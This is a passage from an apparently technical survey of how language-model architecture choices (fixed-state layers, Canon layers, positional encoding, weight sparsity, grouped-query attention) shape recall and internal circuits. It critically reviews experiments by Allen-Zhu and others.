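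So Mamba's state space layers can express two-layer induction and can learn it in training. But when Arora and colleagues trained models with the same kind of layers and no convolution on the basic task, the models learned neither this circuit nor any other that worked. The tree task had a far smaller vocabulary and twice as many passes over the training data, and its common pairs may have helped the model get some answers right early in training. Any of these differences could have made the circuit easier to learn, and separating their effects would take an experiment that changes one at a time.

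All of this evidence comes from small models trained on artificial lookup tasks. A language model must learn many other things with the same weights, and it may have several ways to find an answer in its context. Even in the toy setting, removing one small component from Mamba changed the circuit it learned on one task and left it with no working circuit on another.

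## Can a model with lower loss be worse at a basic skill?

Yes, and the clearest case comes from 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same trillion tokens of text. Fixed-state models had lower perplexity on Wikipedia articles than a plain transformer. But when a prompt stated five people's birth years among 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, no fixed-state model recalled the right year more than 68.2% of the time, while the transformer did so over 97% of the time. Allen-Zhu ran these experiments for Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, dated December 2025 but released in November 2026. Part 4.1, from May 2025, had compared the same designs at a much smaller scale.

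### Five tasks that isolate skills

Allen-Zhu objects to comparing models by perplexity, partly because models learn different skills at different speeds. Mamba often has lower perplexity early in training because it memorises quickly, yet it does poorly on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. Comparing perplexities after a short run therefore favours models that memorise quickly.

Part 4.1 replaces ordinary text with five artificial tasks. Each model trains from scratch on one task and has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Most have fewer than 100 million parameters.

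| Task | What the model has to do | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Read the shuffled links of a loop, then name the item k links after a given one | Depth of reasoning |
| Brevo | Read a graph of dependencies, then list everything a given item depends on, in a valid order | Breadth of reasoning |
| Capo | Memorise invented biographies after seeing each 100 times | Storing knowledge |
| Mano | Evaluate expressions such as (a × b) + (c − d), keeping the remainder after division by 23 | Using stored knowledge |
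| Lano | Produce strings that obey a nested grammar | Hierarchical structure |

For example, a Depo loop might have the links D→A, B→C, A→B and C→D. C is two links after A. With k = 1, the task is the key-value lookup of earlier sections, and each further hop uses the last answer as the next key. All designs get the same limited number of examples, so Allen-Zhu treats a failure as a sign of slow learning, not proof that a design can't learn the skill.

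### Canon layers

These experiments led Allen-Zhu to Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it:

h′_t = h_t + w₀ ⊙ h_t + w₁ ⊙ h_{t−1} + w₂ ⊙ h_{t−2} + w₃ ⊙ h_{t−3}

Here h_t is the vector at position t, each w is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Separate weights for each entry matter. Using one number per neighbour can make a model worse, while even random weights that stay fixed during training bring large gains. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that a distinct pattern of weights for each distance lets later layers distinguish the neighbours.

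A Canon layer can go before attention (position A), on the queries, keys and values (B), before the MLP (C) or inside the MLP (D). Using all four positions adds only 0.07–0.15% to the parameter count of a transformer with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The short convolutions in Mamba and Gated DeltaNet are at position B and lack the separate h_t term, which passes the original vector through unchanged.

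On Depo, a transformer trained on chains of up to eight hops scored close to zero at four hops. With Canon layers, it exceeded 50% at eight hops. Easier lookup can't account for such a large gain, because a Canon layer saves at most one attention layer. Canon layers in the first block alone recovered only a small part of the improvement. In some runs they didn't change how fast the model learned one-hop questions but made a large difference on longer chains.

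Allen-Zhu argues that models learn one hop first, then two, and so on. Each new hop needs details that the previous one could discard, so training has to correct earlier layers at earlier tokens. Canon layers give those corrections a direct path between neighbouring positions. This explanation fits the learning curves, but it extends a theory of simpler networks, and Part 4.1 doesn't probe the models' internal features, which could confirm it. Allen-Zhu considers whether a model can learn a circuit far more important than whether it can express one.

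When every design had Canon layers, transformers still handled chains two to four times as long as fixed-state models did. Fixed-state models stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter.

### Sixty-four larger runs

Part 4.2 tests these findings on web text, with 64 training runs at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters and 1 or 2 trillion tokens each. Sixteen runs compare transformers with and without Canon layers. The other 48 cover Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and gated linear attention, a simpler design that decays its memory and adds each new key-value pair. All three keep their built-in convolutions, and half of their runs add Canon layers at positions A, C and D.

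Allen-Zhu tested a wide range of learning rates, then trained every model at the best two or three. The plain 8B transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia had reported for a similar model with the same data and budget, so the baseline is not weak. The fixed-state models had the same memory per layer and the same division of parameters, and were trained on identical batches of text.

Allen-Zhu also changed the output gate of gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. This gate rescales what a layer has read from its memory:

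o → RMSNorm(o) ⊙ silu(G·h)

Here o is the memory's output, h is the layer's input, RMSNorm standardises the size of o, and silu is a smooth activation function. The matrix G can take up a third of the layer's parameters. Replacing it with a product of two thin matrices with inner dimension 16 cut the gate at 8B from 1.07 billion parameters to 6.55 million, and the freed parameters went to the rest of the layer. Allen-Zhu expected training to produce only simple uses of the gate, in line with the maxim, but did not measure what the gates learned or publish the comparisons with the original designs.

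Canon layers improved transformers in every setting. The worst run with them had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. At 8B, the transformer with Canon layers matched the plain one's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens. The transformers with Canon layers also used rotary position encoding on only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the gains come from the two changes combined.

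### Recalling a birth year

In the recall task, five sentences each give a person's birth year, in the form "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]." Unrelated Wikipedia text separates them, and at the end of the prompt the model has to give the first person's year. Recalling the last person's year would be easier, because the model could copy the most recent year. Guessing among the five years would score 20%.

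The table shows the 8B models. Recall is with 2,000 tokens of background text, and its limits apply with or without Canon layers.

| Design | Perplexity, plain | Perplexity, with Canon | Benchmarks, plain | Benchmarks, with Canon | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.60 | 9.19 | 66.9% | 67.7% | above 97% |
| Mamba-2 | 9.36 | 9.32 | 67.3% | 67.2% | at most 68.2% |
| Gated linear attention | 9.47 | 9.22 | 67.6% | 68.0% | at most 68.2% |
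| Gated DeltaNet | 9.38 | 9.20 | 68.0% | 68.2% | at most 68.2% |

Every model at every size scored at least 99.1% without background text, so they could all do the basic task. With 500 tokens of background, the transformers stayed at 99.5% or above, while fixed-state models scored 94.9–98.2% at 8B and as low as 72.5% at 1.3B. With 4,000 tokens, the best 8B fixed-state model scored 50.2%, compared with 94.6% for the transformer with Canon layers.

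The plain fixed-state models have a small advantage in perplexity, at 0.014 to 0.025 nats per word. Their greater capacity for stored knowledge could produce this advantage even if they were seriously weak at recall, as we would expect from the argument against average loss. The benchmarks also mostly test stored knowledge, so they can miss the same weakness.

With Canon layers, the transformer and Gated DeltaNet have nearly the same loss, with perplexities of 9.19 and 9.20, a difference of about 0.001 nats. Yet at the same learning rate, the transformer recalled the right year 98.2% of the time and Gated DeltaNet 68.2%. A 1.3B transformer with Canon layers had a far worse perplexity, 13.17, but still scored 93.1% with 4,000 background tokens, well above every 8B fixed-state model. For this skill, architecture is a better predictor than loss, although details within the transformer also matter.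 Without Canon layers, the 1.3B transformer scored only 39.8% at that length, where the full prompt can slightly exceed the 4,096 tokens it trained on.

These are differences in behaviour, and Allen-Zhu did not patch the models to identify the circuits behind them. The transformers may well use induction while the fixed-state models use some less reliable circuit. Part 4.2 acknowledges that accuracy alone can't show whether a fixed-state model failed to store the year or failed to read it back.

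### Why single-needle tests miss the gap

The usual test of long-context recall hides one artificial sentence, the needle, in a long text. An example needle is "One of the special magic numbers for [word] is: 7392041." With 500 tokens of text, all the models in Part 4.2 scored at least 99.4%. Two of the 8B fixed-state models scored 100% on the easiest version at 8,000 tokens, twice their training length.

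Allen-Zhu argues that the needle looks so unlike its surroundings that a model gets a strong cue to keep it, whereas a birth year blends in. The number of facts probably matters too. If the text contains only one magic number, a model can remember it and answer without linking it to the word, but with five birth years it has to link each year to a name. Fixed-state models still made mistakes when Allen-Zhu tried cities, colleges and other wordings. A test with a single birth year would help separate the two explanations.

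### Is the memory too small?

Allen-Zhu argues that this task comes nowhere near the limit on what a fixed-size memory can hold, which is the standard explanation for weak recall. Each fact pairs one of 160 million possible names with one of 60 possible years, so five facts amount to about 166 bits, while each layer of the 8B fixed-state models stores roughly a million numbers.

Allen-Zhu therefore thinks the likely obstacle is learning. The question comes last, so a fixed-state model has to learn to keep the facts in memory while it processes other text. A transformer keeps every token, so it doesn't need to learn this.

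The raw size of a model's memory overstates how much the model can easily retrieve. At 8B parameters, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet divide each layer's memory among 32 heads, whose keys have 128 numbers each. At most 128 such keys can be at right angles to one another, so a head that stores something for each of 2,000 tokens will mix up its entries unless it learns what to ignore or erase. The memory is large enough if the model learns to be selective, so capacity and learning are hard to treat as rival explanations.

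Other studies disagree about whether training or memory size matters more. Okpekpe and Orvieto attribute most of the difference between transformers and fixed-state models to training, although their fixed-state models also improved with more memory. *Latest Exact Match Attention* reports that neither raising nor lowering the peak learning rate improved Gated DeltaNet's long-range recall, and predicts that a larger memory would let the model handle more pairs.

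Allen-Zhu's comparison across sizes can't settle this, because from the 1.3B models to the 8B models the memory in each layer doubled, but the training texts for fixed-state models shrank from 16,384 tokens to 4,096. A better test would change only the memory size or only the amount of training.

### Does the delta rule do more than local mixing?

Gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet differ mainly in how they update their memory. In the notation introduced earlier for Gated DeltaNet, the simpler design uses

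S_t = S_{t−1} · Diag(α_t) + v_t · k_tᵀ

where α_t fades each column of the memory at its own rate. Gated DeltaNet adds the delta rule, which revises what the memory already holds under the key.

Without extra Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet had the lower training loss and led the benchmark average by 0.4 to 1.1 points. With them, the two loss curves nearly coincided and the averages were within 0.3 points. Allen-Zhu infers that the delta rule mostly supplies local mixing, which Canon layers provide more cheaply. (The small bumps in the curves also line up, but this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since both models saw the same batches in the same order.)

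The inference rests on loss and benchmark scores, which Allen-Zhu's own recall results show to be poor guides to skills that depend on the context. The same two designs, both with Canon layers and 2,000 background tokens, recalled birth years as follows:

| Size | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 48.3% | 47.9% |
| 3B | 71.4% | 54.9% |
| 8B | 66.6% | 68.2% |

Each score comes from 1,000 questions, so chance in the choice of questions can't plausibly explain a 16.5-point gap at 3B. Random variation in training might, since Allen-Zhu used only one random seed, and in Part 4.1 changing the seed alone moved scores on one retrieval benchmark by up to 9 points. Whatever the cause, nearly equal loss did not guarantee equal recall. The gap favours the simpler design, so these results provide no evidence that the delta rule improves recall once Canon layers are present.

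Two components can also have overlapping benefits without doing the same job, for instance if a benchmark leaves little room for improvement. Removing the built-in convolution from Gated DeltaNet tests more directly whether the delta rule can replace local mixing. When Allen-Zhu did this in Part 4.1, performance barely changed on Depo and Brevo but collapsed on Mano and Lano. The delta rule therefore seems able to replace local mixing on some tasks but not others.

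*What Matters in Linearizing Language Models* (Haller, Golde and Akbik, 2025) offers apparent evidence that the delta rule does more. Haller and colleagues replaced the attention in a 1.7-billion-parameter transformer with various fixed-state layers, then trained each new model to imitate the original. On a single-needle test at 2,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet scored 81.8% and gated linear attention 0%. However, the standard code for gated linear attention leaves out the short convolution that Gated DeltaNet includes (Part 4.1). If Haller and colleagues kept those defaults, the missing convolution could explain much of the gap. Plain DeltaNet, which has the delta rule but no fading, scored 96.2% at 1,000 tokens but also 0% at 2,000, so the delta rule alone was not enough.

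The delta rule might also make training easier. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that DeltaNet worked over about as wide a range of learning rates as a transformer, unlike Mamba and Mamba-2. They suggest that Mamba's fading weakens the training signal from distant tokens and that DeltaNet's update avoids this. Their DeltaNet also had a larger memory, which may have helped.

### Could learning rates explain the differences?

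Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba works well only in a narrow range of learning rates, which could make any comparison misleading, but this doesn't appear in every experiment. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes a similar search in which pure state space models performed well at different learning rates, though some hybrids with many state space layers had a narrow best range. The ranking of the designs stayed mostly the same for rates between 0.0001 and 0.001.

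Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap between transformers and fixed-state models in Part 4.2. Allen-Zhu reports each model's best score across its learning rates. The fixed-state models were trained with three learning rates at 1.3B and 3B, compared with two for the transformers, and they took two to three times as many training steps on the same number of tokens. Even so, the weaker transformer beat the best fixed-state model at every size and at every background length from 500 to 4,000 tokens. Small differences among the fixed-state models are much less certain, because two or three learning rates with a single seed give little information about ordinary variation between runs.

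### Two-hop questions

In a harder version of the task, the prompt gives three people's birth years and then links each person to a new one. If Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of" with 1987. It must find Ann first and then her year, without writing anything in between. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

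Without background text, every model in Part 4.2 scored within 5 points of guessing, except the 8B transformers, which reached about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared with 500 background tokens. A score of 50% may not require two hops, because a model that could rule out one of the three years and guess between the others would also reach 50%. The same models were nearly perfect on one-hop questions without background text, so the difficulty is in the second hop. Allen-Zhu also tried several kinds of hybrid, and none could do the task reliably.

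Transformers can learn such chains. In Part 4.1, a transformer with Canon layers and about a hundredth as many parameters reached high accuracy on chains of 16 hops after training on many examples of every length up to 16. The failure at 8B therefore probably comes more from the training text than from the design, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in training.

Near-chance scores make it impossible to rank designs on this skill. Two designs that both score 34% could differ greatly in how quickly they would learn it from better data, as transformers and fixed-state models did on Depo. Larger runs might show the difference, but a single 8B run costs roughly $100,000, and three-hop questions would probably need even larger runs. Allen-Zhu therefore prefers to compare designs on small artificial tasks, which cost a hundredth to a thousandth as much per run. But these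 tasks measure how fast a design learns a skill from data that teaches it well, and web text may never do that.

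## Do smaller design choices within the transformer change its circuits?

Changing how some attention layers receive position information can change how a transformer looks things up, even when its loss on ordinary text barely changes. The evidence is fairly good, because researchers trained the versions side by side. Forcing most weights to zero gives much smaller circuits at the same loss, but the sparse models also differ from ordinary ones in size. The evidence is weakest for the claim that sharing keys and values among heads concentrates circuits in a few places, because it comes from two model families with different training data.

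### Three ways to find an item in a list

Most current transformers use RoPE (rotary position embedding), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens. A layer with NoPE (no position embedding) gets no such position signal, although it can recover some order because each token attends only to earlier ones. Many designs also alternate global layers, which attend to the whole text, with local layers, which attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens.

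Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three ways in which a model can retrieve an item. They use pairs of prompts like this one:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale | Joe loves jam | Pete loves pie | Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Counterfactual | Joe loves ale | Ann loves pie | Pete loves jam | Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

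They use activation patching at a chosen layer, replacing the state at the end of the original prompt with the state from the counterfactual run. Each mechanism now leads to a different answer:

- If the model answers "jam", the state carried a place in the list. Ann is second in the counterfactual prompt, and jam is second in the original. This is positional retrieval.
- If it answers "ale", the state carried the name Ann, and the model looked up what Ann loves in the original. This is lexical retrieval, the closest of the three to induction.
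- If it answers "pie", the state carried a pointer to the word "pie" itself. This is reflexive retrieval.
- If it still answers "tea", the patch had no effect.

Attention only looks backward, which explains why reflexive retrieval seems roundabout. For the question "Who loves tea?", the model can't tag Tim with "tea", because "tea" comes after "Tim". It has to find Tim in some earlier step and then point to him. The choice of layer to patch also matters, because a patch made too late would carry over a finished answer. To rule this out, the researchers use counterfactual answers that don't occur in the original prompt and pick the last layer at which the model doesn't yet produce them.

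Models mix the three mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that in a list of 20 entries, positional retrieval dominated at the beginning and end but explained only about 20% of one model's answers in the middle, where positional information became less precise.

### A split among 22 open models

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran this test on 22 open instruction-tuned models from eight families. They used 29 tasks, with 20 entries per list and 1,000 prompt pairs per task, and summarised each model by its positional ratio:

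r = P / (L + R)

Here P, L and R are the shares of answers that indicate positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval.

Thirteen of the models use RoPE the same way in every layer, and the other nine vary the encoding by layer. For example, Gemma-3 rotates at different speeds in its local and global layers, and Command R7B uses NoPE in its global layers. The ratio was at least 0.59 in every uniform RoPE model and at most 0.53 in every mixed-encoding model. The extremes were 1.85 for the largest Qwen2.5 and 0.28 for the smallest Gemma-4. Gemma-2 has sliding windows but uses the same RoPE in every layer, and its ratios of 0.65 to 0.98 place it with the uniform models.

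The two groups have similar ratios at the boundary. Llama-3.1 8B has a ratio of 0.59, with 24.1% positional, 23.1% lexical and 17.4% reflexive answers. Command R7B has a ratio of 0.53, with 21.8%, 23.8% and 17.5%. Other differences between models change the ratio much more. Llama-3.1 70B has a ratio of 1.05, far above the 8B version. Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B use the same encoding, but their ratios are 0.92 and 1.28. The clean split also appears only when the tasks are pooled, and many answers fit no mechanism. In Gemma-4 12B, the patch had no effect 40% of the time. The survey gives good reason to suspect that positional encoding matters, but it can't separate the effect of encoding from those of other differences between the families.

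### Removing RoPE from the global layers

The better evidence comes from three models that Qiao, Xu and colleagues had already trained and released in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026). Each has 665 million parameters and 30 layers. The first uses global attention with RoPE throughout. The second replaces every other layer with a local one that attends to 128 tokens. The third has the same local layers but uses NoPE in the global ones. All three trained on about 100 billion tokens in texts of up to 16,000 tokens, then on 5 billion more in texts of up to 32,000.

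Because such small models fail most of the 29 tasks, Enouen and Galhotra used only the simplest, in which the prompt assigns objects to lettered boxes. They tested each model on 10,000 prompt pairs:

| Training stage | Design | Positional | Lexical | Ratio | Place in list, read by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | RoPE, all layers global | 17.6% | 56.6% | 0.30 | 94.8% |
| 16K | RoPE, half the layers local | 19.4% | 46.6% | 0.40 | 91.6% |
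| 16K | RoPE in local layers, NoPE in global | 10.0% | 68.6% | 0.14 | 82.7% |
| 32K | RoPE, all layers global | 15.9% | 60.6% | 0.26 | 94.9% |
| 32K | RoPE, half the layers local | 16.2% | 57.5% | 0.27 | 92.7% |
| 32K | RoPE in local layers, NoPE in global | 9.5% | 71.9% | 0.13 | 83.9% |

The NoPE model's ratio was about half that of the ordinary RoPE model at both stages. Sliding windows alone did not lower the ratio.

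All three models rely mainly on lexical retrieval for this task, so the design change altered the degree of that reliance. There also seems to be only one training run per design, and the 32K models are continuations of the 16K ones, so they don't count as a replication. The ratio can also drift with little extra training. It fell from 0.40 to 0.27 in the model with windows and RoPE after only 5% more. Still, the NoPE model clearly has the lowest ratio each time, and the direction of the effect agrees with the survey of larger models.

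Enouen and Galhotra report no losses for these models. Qiao and colleagues found that NoPE in the global layers left validation loss "nearly unchanged", but they list no exact values at this size. Average accuracy on 19 short benchmarks was 40.46% for the ordinary model, 41.31% with windows and 41.32% with windows and NoPE. Their comparison comes close to matching loss between models whose circuits differ.

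However, the validation text consisted of web documents with a median length of 269 tokens, which rarely require long-range lookup. Qiao and colleagues also measured perplexity on long government reports, counting only the tokens that are much easier to predict with distant context. NoPE was substantially better on these tokens. Whether the models have equal loss therefore depends on the text used to measure it.

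### Why would the model lose track of places?

For positional retrieval, the model must first mark each item with its place in the list, then use that mark to look the item up. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that mixed encoding makes the marking harder to learn. The layers that receive positional information attend to only 128 tokens, and the layers that attend to the whole text must infer positions without it.

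To test this, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activations. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a probe for an item's place in the list, where guessing would score 5%. Accuracy was about 95% for the ordinary model and 83% to 84% for the NoPE model. A second probe, for the object in the box, stayed near 99% for every model. An item's place was therefore harder to read from the NoPE model's activations, but the box's content was not.

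The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. At the 16K stage, windows with RoPE made places slightly harder for the probe to read, yet the positional ratio rose. The lists are also short. If each item takes about seven tokens, 20 items take about 140, barely more than one window, so the local layers could see almost the whole list. Varying the window size would be a more direct test. If the explanation is right, a smaller window should strengthen the shift and a larger one should weaken it, but Enouen and Galhotra leave this for later work.

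They also briefly examined three models that combine attention with recurrent layers. The positional ratio was 0.72 for Qwen3.5 4B, 0.59 for RecurrentGemma 2B and 0.60 for Granite-4.0-H 1B, all above the range of the mixed-encoding models. Granite's attention layers have no positional encoding, but its Mamba-2 layers read the text in order and might supply positional information over the text's whole length, which would fit the proposed cause. However, nearly half of the answers from Granite and RecurrentGemma matched none of the three mechanisms, so their ratios describe only part of what these models do.

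### Better at finding everything, worse at telling keys apart

On RULER, a set of 13 long-text tasks, the NoPE model scored 58.3% at 16,000 tokens and the ordinary model scored 47.1%. The gains were largest when the model had to return several numbers and no wrong key competed with the right ones. Enouen and Galhotra therefore built a task with competing wrong keys. The text contains four numbers, each labelled with a key of four hyphenated words, and the model has to give the number for one key. Guessing among the four would score 25%. The keys become harder to tell apart as they share more words.

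| Length | Design | Several keys queried | One of four keys, no shared words | One of four keys, two shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | RoPE, all layers global | 35.0% | 97.0% | 84.6% |
| 16K | RoPE, half the layers local | 38.4% | 92.6% | 75.4% |
| 16K | RoPE in local layers, NoPE in global | 85.7% | 88.2% | 57.4% |
| 32K | RoPE, all layers global | 30.5% | 96.8% | 82.6% |
| 32K | RoPE, half the layers local | 37.9% | 82.6% | 57.4% |
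| 32K | RoPE in local layers, NoPE in global | 65.7% | 76.0% | 46.8% |

The ranking reverses between the two kinds of task. Enouen and Galhotra attribute the reversal to the shift from positional retrieval to lexical and reflexive retrieval, which finds relevant content well but confuses similar keys.

The sliding windows complicate this account because they alone lowered accuracy by 25 points at 32K with two shared words, although they hardly changed the positional ratio. When the model with windows and RoPE was wrong, it often returned none of the four numbers, while the NoPE model usually returned the number of a wrong key. When error types are combined with accuracy, a wrong key's number made up about 15% of all answers from the ordinary model, 22% with windows and 44% with windows and NoPE. Most of the extra confusion between keys therefore came with NoPE.

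It's less clear that the retrieval mechanism causes the confusion. A model that retrieves by place must still match the queried key to locate the right place, so similar keys should cause confusion there as well. Nobody has yet changed the mechanism inside one of these models and checked whether the confusion changes too.

### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron reads from every entry of the residual stream, so even a simple behaviour can involve thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models without most of these connections. After each optimizer update, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all weights active and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training.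 In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The models also kept only about a quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

This is partly an architectural choice and partly a training method. The developer fixes the number of connections, but training decides which ones survive.

The models were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues measured their circuits with 20 small tasks that each had two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. The search learns an on-off switch for every node. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. A node that is off is fixed at its average value over the training text. The search balances low loss on the task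 against a small number of active nodes. A circuit's size is its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights between active nodes.

At the same pretraining loss, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than a dense model's. In the sparse models, switching off only the circuit's nodes badly damaged task performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of the 16-fold gap may come from counting edges. If ten active channels feed ten active neurons in a dense layer, the circuit includes 100 edges, because every weight is nonzero. The same 20 nodes in a sparse layer might have only ten edges. Counting nodes instead would avoid this problem. The sparse models also need far more total parameters, including zeros, to reach the same loss, so the comparison changes width as well as sparsity. Widening a sparse model while keeping the number of nonzero weights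 constant lowered its loss and shrank its circuits.

### A circuit for closing a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow completely. Given the code `print("hello`, the model has to choose the closing mark.

First, the earliest MLP layer processes the token that contains the opening quotation mark. One neuron activates for either kind of mark, signaling that a string has opened. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the type.

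An attention head in a later layer then uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the final token is always positive, so the head attends to the quotation mark that opened the string. It copies the value from there, and the value's sign determines which closing mark's logit rises. For `print('hello`, the key is the same but the value is negative, so the model closes the string with a single quotation mark.

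Another circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. Given `current = set()`, one head copies the name `current` to the position of `set()`. When `current` appears later, a second head looks up that name and retrieves the type. Induction works the same way, with one head tagging a position and a second looking up the tag. In this case, sparsity seems to have reduced the number of parts without changing the familiar algorithm, although Gao and colleagues did not trace the same task in a dense model.

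A circuit for closing nested lists measures depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal. This prediction held in the unpruned model, which started to close nested lists with too few brackets as they grew longer.

### What sparsity costs, and what came next

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. This was still difficult as of November 2026, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

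*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeats the main experiment on models trained on simple English stories, this time measuring circuit size by the number of nodes. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks. On the third, only some of them did, and the difference was smaller. The sparse models' advantage therefore doesn't come entirely from counting edges.

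The same researcher then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Pruning can evidently assemble a mechanism that the full model doesn't use, so a circuit found this way may not be the model's own. These experiments set inactive nodes to zero instead of to their average, which may have made the problem worse.

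Other groups have tried to make models sparse with less compute. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that penalises attention connections in already trained models of up to 7 billion parameters. The models kept their original loss with about 0.4% of the connections, and circuits for specific tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites the weight matrices of GPT-2 Small, a dense model, as products of sparse ones. After a little retraining, the converted model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained sparsely from the start with about as many active weights. The conversion used less than 1% as many training tokens as training the sparse model from scratch.

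Deleting weights from a trained model, known as pruning, doesn't seem to be enough to simplify its circuits. It didn't do so in the two vision transformers studied in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026). The researchers suspect that a network has to reorganise its computation around the missing weights, which pruning gives it little chance to do.

These results leave little doubt that models with equal loss can have circuits of very different sizes. They are weaker evidence that architecture causes the difference, since a penalty added late in training can shrink an existing transformer's circuits. Dense models may also be simpler than they look. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a dense model's computation as sparsely with ordinary MLP neurons as with features extracted by separate, specially trained networks.

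### Sharing keys and values between heads

In standard multi-head attention, every query head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share one set. For instance, each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads, so six query heads share each key-value head.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that sharing keys and values between attention heads concentrates circuits in fewer heads and makes large models easier to study. It compares three Qwen2.5 models, which share them through grouped-query attention, with three Pythia models, which use standard attention. The tasks were induction on random tokens, recall of facts such as the capital of France, and indirect object identification, in which the model should complete a sentence like "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with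 "Mary". For each task, Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%. This took 1 to 6 removals in the Qwen2.5 models and 2 to 135 in the Pythia models.

The high end of Pythia's range, 135, is misleading. It comes from factual recall in Pythia-160M, which has only 144 attention heads. Losing 94% of them leaves the model with almost no attention, so the number hardly describes a circuit.

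A more serious problem is that "one removal" means different things in the two families. Venkatesh notes in an appendix that removing one key-value head disables all the query heads that share it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the top five heads for indirect object identification are heads 6 to 10 in layer 0, which all share a single key-value head, so they may be one ablation listed five times.

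If each removal in Qwen2.5 takes out a key-value head, a fairer measure is the share of all key-value heads that a circuit needs. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 56 key-value heads and Pythia-1.4B has 384. The larger Qwen2.5 model has 112 and the larger Pythia model has 1,024.

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 2 (0.5%) | 1 (1.8%) | 3 (0.3%) | 1 (0.9%) |
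| Induction | 22 (5.7%) | 6 (10.7%) | 28 (2.7%) | 6 (5.4%) |
| Factual recall, same facts within each family | 50 (13.0%) | 1 (1.8%) | 93 (9.1%) | 1 (0.9%) |

By this measure, Pythia's circuits are the more concentrated ones on two of the three tasks. Only factual recall still favours Qwen2.5.

The factual recall result may reflect general damage to the model. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head is in layer 0, the first layer, and every later layer depends on that layer's output. Removing the head takes out half or a quarter of the layer's attention, which might damage almost anything the model does. The same layer is also critical for indirect object identification, as we would expect if the damage were general. Venkatesh also removed a random head for comparison, which caused no harm, but that head came from a middle layer. A better control would remove a different key-value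 head from layer 0. Measuring the loss on unrelated text after each removal would also help.

At one point, the text gives eight as the number of removals needed to break factual recall in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and presents the drop to one in the larger models as a "phase transition". The table, however, gives one removal for all three sizes. The sizes did differ in a separate test, where removing all attention in layer 0 cut accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by more than 90% in the other two. But all three models use grouped-query attention, so it can't explain that difference by itself.

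Even with these problems fixed, the two families would differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. They also received differently worded prompts for the factual questions. The choice of questions also affects the result: Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the questions that every Pythia model answered correctly, but only 4 on the larger set that it answered correctly itself.

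A rough check on other models shows no clear difference between standard and grouped-query attention. Bayram (2026) counted the heads that attend to a hidden passphrase in a long text in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*. These made up 4.1% and 8.5% of heads in two models with standard attention, and 4.6% and 7.5% in two with grouped-query attention. The four models differ in many other ways, and a count of heads doesn't measure how many of them the model could do without.

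A related design, multi-head latent attention, computes all of a layer's keys and values from one compressed vector. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that all five induction heads in one such model were in the same layer. The researchers suggest that the shared vector forces the heads into one layer, but this is still a hypothesis because they did not compare the model with an otherwise identical standard one.

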